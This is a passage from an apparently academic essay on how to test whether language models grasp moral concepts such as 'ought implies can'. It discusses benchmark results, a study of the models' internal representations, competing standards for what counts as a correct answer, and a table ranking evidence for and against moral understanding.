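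The second experiment used 12 new stories with irrelevant details added and morally loaded words taken out. Three of the six models now did worse than people at identifying the relevant features. The differences were modest in both directions: the estimates imply that judges would prefer the features GPT-4o identified to a person's about 58% of the time in the first experiment, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's about 41% of the time in the second. Because the new stories differed from the old ones in several ways, we can't tell whether the models had trouble with the extra detail, the missing loaded words or the unfamiliar material. The judges also didn't prefer professional philosophers' responses to other people's, which raises some doubt about how well their preferences measure moral skill.

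The first experiment resembles a test of OIC that uses only the published story about Walter, where the inability is obvious. In a harder version, the tester could mention in passing that the only bridge to the airport is closed, among details about the weather and Brown's luggage. In a later study, Kilov and colleagues found that newer models handled irrelevant material well. They caution that a model could get a perfect score by producing the same generic list every time, so stability is necessary but not sufficient for moral sensitivity.

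Experts disagree about what these results show. May does not believe that current AI systems are morally competent, while Lazar thinks that competence at reasoning about single written cases is either solved or solvable. They might also interpret the results of MoReBench differently. This benchmark contains 1,000 scenarios with experts' criteria for good reasoning. MINT Lab reports that models met 77.5% of the criteria about avoiding harm but only 41.5% of those about logical reasoning, as we would expect if the models had learned inoffensive conclusions without the arguments for them. Lazar objects that nobody measured how people would score, and that scores rose significantly after Lazar and a colleague removed ambiguities from the criteria.

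Even if Lazar is right about single cases, conceptual constraints are mostly about how judgments fit together. Lazar considers this coherence the harder problem. To test it, Lazar's lab wrote "ladders" of seven statements, each describing a slightly better outcome than the last, and had models choose between each statement and a fixed alternative. A coherent model should choose the statement more often as the outcome improves. The best models scored between 70% and 80%, so they could reason sensibly about each case and still make choices that didn't fit together.

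### Structure inside the models

Researchers can also look for signs of understanding in a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes as it processes a text. Li, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, did this for 23 models using prototype theory, which holds that people organize a concept around its clearest cases. Murder, for example, is a more typical harm than a slap. They sorted about 16,000 everyday actions, already judged by crowdworkers, into pairs of opposed categories such as care and harm. For each category, they averaged a model's activity over the clearest cases to get a prototype. They then measured how similar the opposed prototypes were, from 1 (pointing the same way) to −1 (pointing in opposite directions).

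On average, the models separated sanctity from degradation well (−0.75), but not care from harm (0.31) or authority from subversion (0.65). Within a category, an action's closeness to the prototype correlated only weakly with how typical it seemed to people (0.37 on average).

This may understate what the models represent. Visiting a sick friend and mocking one are moral opposites, but averaging the activity over every word would make them look alike because they share a subject. Other researchers have found more structure. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that models learn to separate moral concepts in a way that matches human judgment. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) finds that models represent moral categories as distinct but related, though the arrangement seems to reflect how often words occur together in their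 training texts.

In a more informative experiment, Li and colleagues trained four models on the same human judgments in two ways. Training on answers raised accuracy on moral questions to between 69% and 78% but left the models' internal structure almost unchanged. Training on the structure changed it far more than it changed the answers. It also generally made the models harder to trick into harmful replies, while training on answers made them easier to trick. A model's score on moral questions can therefore rise without a matching change in how it organizes moral concepts, as we would expect from the facsimile problem.

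Categories like harm and loyalty are fairly different from "ought" and "can". For OIC, researchers could try altering the part of a model's activity that represents Walter's inability to see whether the verdict also changes.

### Three standards for the right answer

So far, "pass" and "failure" have mostly meant keeping or breaking the philosophers' principle. Testers could instead compare models with ordinary people's answers, or with what people would accept on reflection. The three standards can disagree about the Adams who chooses to stay at home:

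| Model's answers | Philosophers' principle | Ordinary answers | Answers on reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not obligated" in every run | Pass | Fail, since most people agreed that he ought to go | Probably pass |
| "He ought to go" in 65% of runs, explained as "he should have left earlier" | Fail, if we take the answer literally | Pass | Probably pass |
| "He ought to go" in 65% of runs, explained as a present duty to do the impossible | Fail | Pass on the first question, fail on the follow-up | Probably fail |

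The best argument for the philosophers' principle is that popular mistakes can't affect it. Kilov and colleagues compare predicting people's moral judgments with predicting their answers in mathematics. A program that predicted those answers perfectly would repeat common errors, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller, and nobody would call it good at mathematics. If OIC is a conceptual truth, the same goes for a model that reproduces the judgments of a confused majority. But philosophers don't agree on the principle. A model that answered as Bradley does would fail this standard, even though Bradley obviously understands "ought".

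The case for comparing a model's answers with ordinary people's is that words mean what speakers use them to mean. If the answers matched in every version of the story, including the odd ones, it would be hard to show that the model used "ought" differently. Similar comparisons are also common. Of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed, 52 compared models with a reference answer, often from crowdworkers or experts, and only 10 assessed whether verdicts were reasonable.

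But this standard counts people's performance errors as correct. It is also becoming harder to apply, because survey participants now use chatbots. Kilov and colleagues cite estimates that between 30% and 90% of responses on online platforms may be compromised, and a study in which language models were involved in up to 45% of submissions. The main experiments on OIC from 2015 to 2017 predate ChatGPT, but a new human baseline could partly measure the models that testers want to compare with it.

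Reflection filters out slips and misreadings but still lets ordinary speakers decide the answer. It is also how Jackson and Pettit arrive at mature folk morality. Hannon's follow-up question and Thompson's interviews both suggest that many people who say "he ought to" would, if pressed, explain that they mean an earlier duty. But nobody has measured what judgments people would settle on after reflection. Interviewers can lead people towards an answer, and a model that changes its answer when a user presses it may not have reflected.

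Lazar prefers a looser standard, which requires an answer to be well reasoned and within a socially acceptable range. A model could then answer that Adams's duty has lapsed, or that he still "ought" to be there in the sense that expresses blame, as long as it didn't confuse the two.

Reflection seems the best standard for culpable inability, because under it a model doesn't lose marks for using "ought" as people do. The choice of standard hardly matters for innocent inability. When researchers asked clearly about Walter in hospital, almost everyone gave the answer that OIC requires, and reflection is unlikely to change that. A model that gets that question wrong fails by all three standards, so that failure should count for more than any number of disputed answers about Adams.

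### Ranking the results

The table runs from the strongest evidence that a model grasps moral concepts like "ought" and "wrong" to the strongest evidence that it doesn't. A single breach of OIC is not at the bottom, because a model might use "ought" in a slightly different sense and still have a moral concept.

| Result | Bearing on the claim |
|---|---|
| Verdicts follow ability in new stories with misleading details, and the model's explanations correctly predict its later verdicts | Strong support |
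| Verdicts follow ability in new stories, but the explanations predict nothing | Moderate support |
| The model answers correctly about the published stories, or endorses "ought implies can" | Very weak support, since imitation would be enough |
| The model answers that Adams ought to go, then withdraws this when the question specifies the time | Hardly any bearing, since people do the same |
| Verdicts change with rewordings that leave people's answers unchanged | Some evidence against |
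| The model answers "still obligated" about Walter in hospital, and the breach survives every check for performance errors | Fairly strong evidence against |
| The model repeatedly gives two identical cases different verdicts in one reply and names no difference, or it breaches several constraints at once | The strongest evidence against |
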